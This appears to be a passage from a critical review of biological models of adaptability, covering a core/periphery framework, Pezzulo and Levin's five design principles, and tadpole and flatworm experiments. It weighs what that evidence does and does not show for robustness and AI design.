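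Shadab and colleagues divide a system into a core, the elements that stay the same over a given period, and a periphery, the elements that change. In an animal, DNA is part of the core, and the connections between neurons are part of the periphery, which handles most new situations. By this definition, the fixed weights of a deployed language model are its core, and the text it is working on is part of its periphery. The distinction is a convenient way to describe how systems adapt, but the paper supports it with examples and does not test whether designs based on it work better. Shadab and colleagues also suggest that changes driven by the brain gradually influence DNA. Learning can affect which mutations prove useful, but what an animal learns is not written into its genes.

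Pezzulo and Levin draw five design principles from living things. Parts at every scale pursue their own goals, bodies assemble themselves from active components, organisms continually rebuild their abilities, they exploit the physics of their bodies, and constant signalling coordinates the whole. They think current AI systems lack much of this.

Two examples challenge highly optimised tolerance. In one experiment, researchers produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails and optic nerves connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain. The tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. In another, flatworms in a barium solution lost their heads, then grew new ones that could function in barium. The new heads differed in the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Neither species is likely to have encountered these conditions during its evolution, so the theory would predict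 fragility.

The examples show that organisms can cope with some disturbances that evolution did not prepare them for, but not how often they do so. Biologists remember a tadpole that sees with its tail more readily than they remember the many experimental changes that kill embryos. Carlson and Doyle could also reply that tadpoles and flatworms are sensitive to other changes, such as altering a single gene. To settle the matter, researchers would need to choose a wide range of unfamiliar disturbances in advance, expose organisms to them, and count the failures as well as the recoveries. Pezzulo and Levin's paper sets out a research programme and does not test the five principles in a machine. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI.
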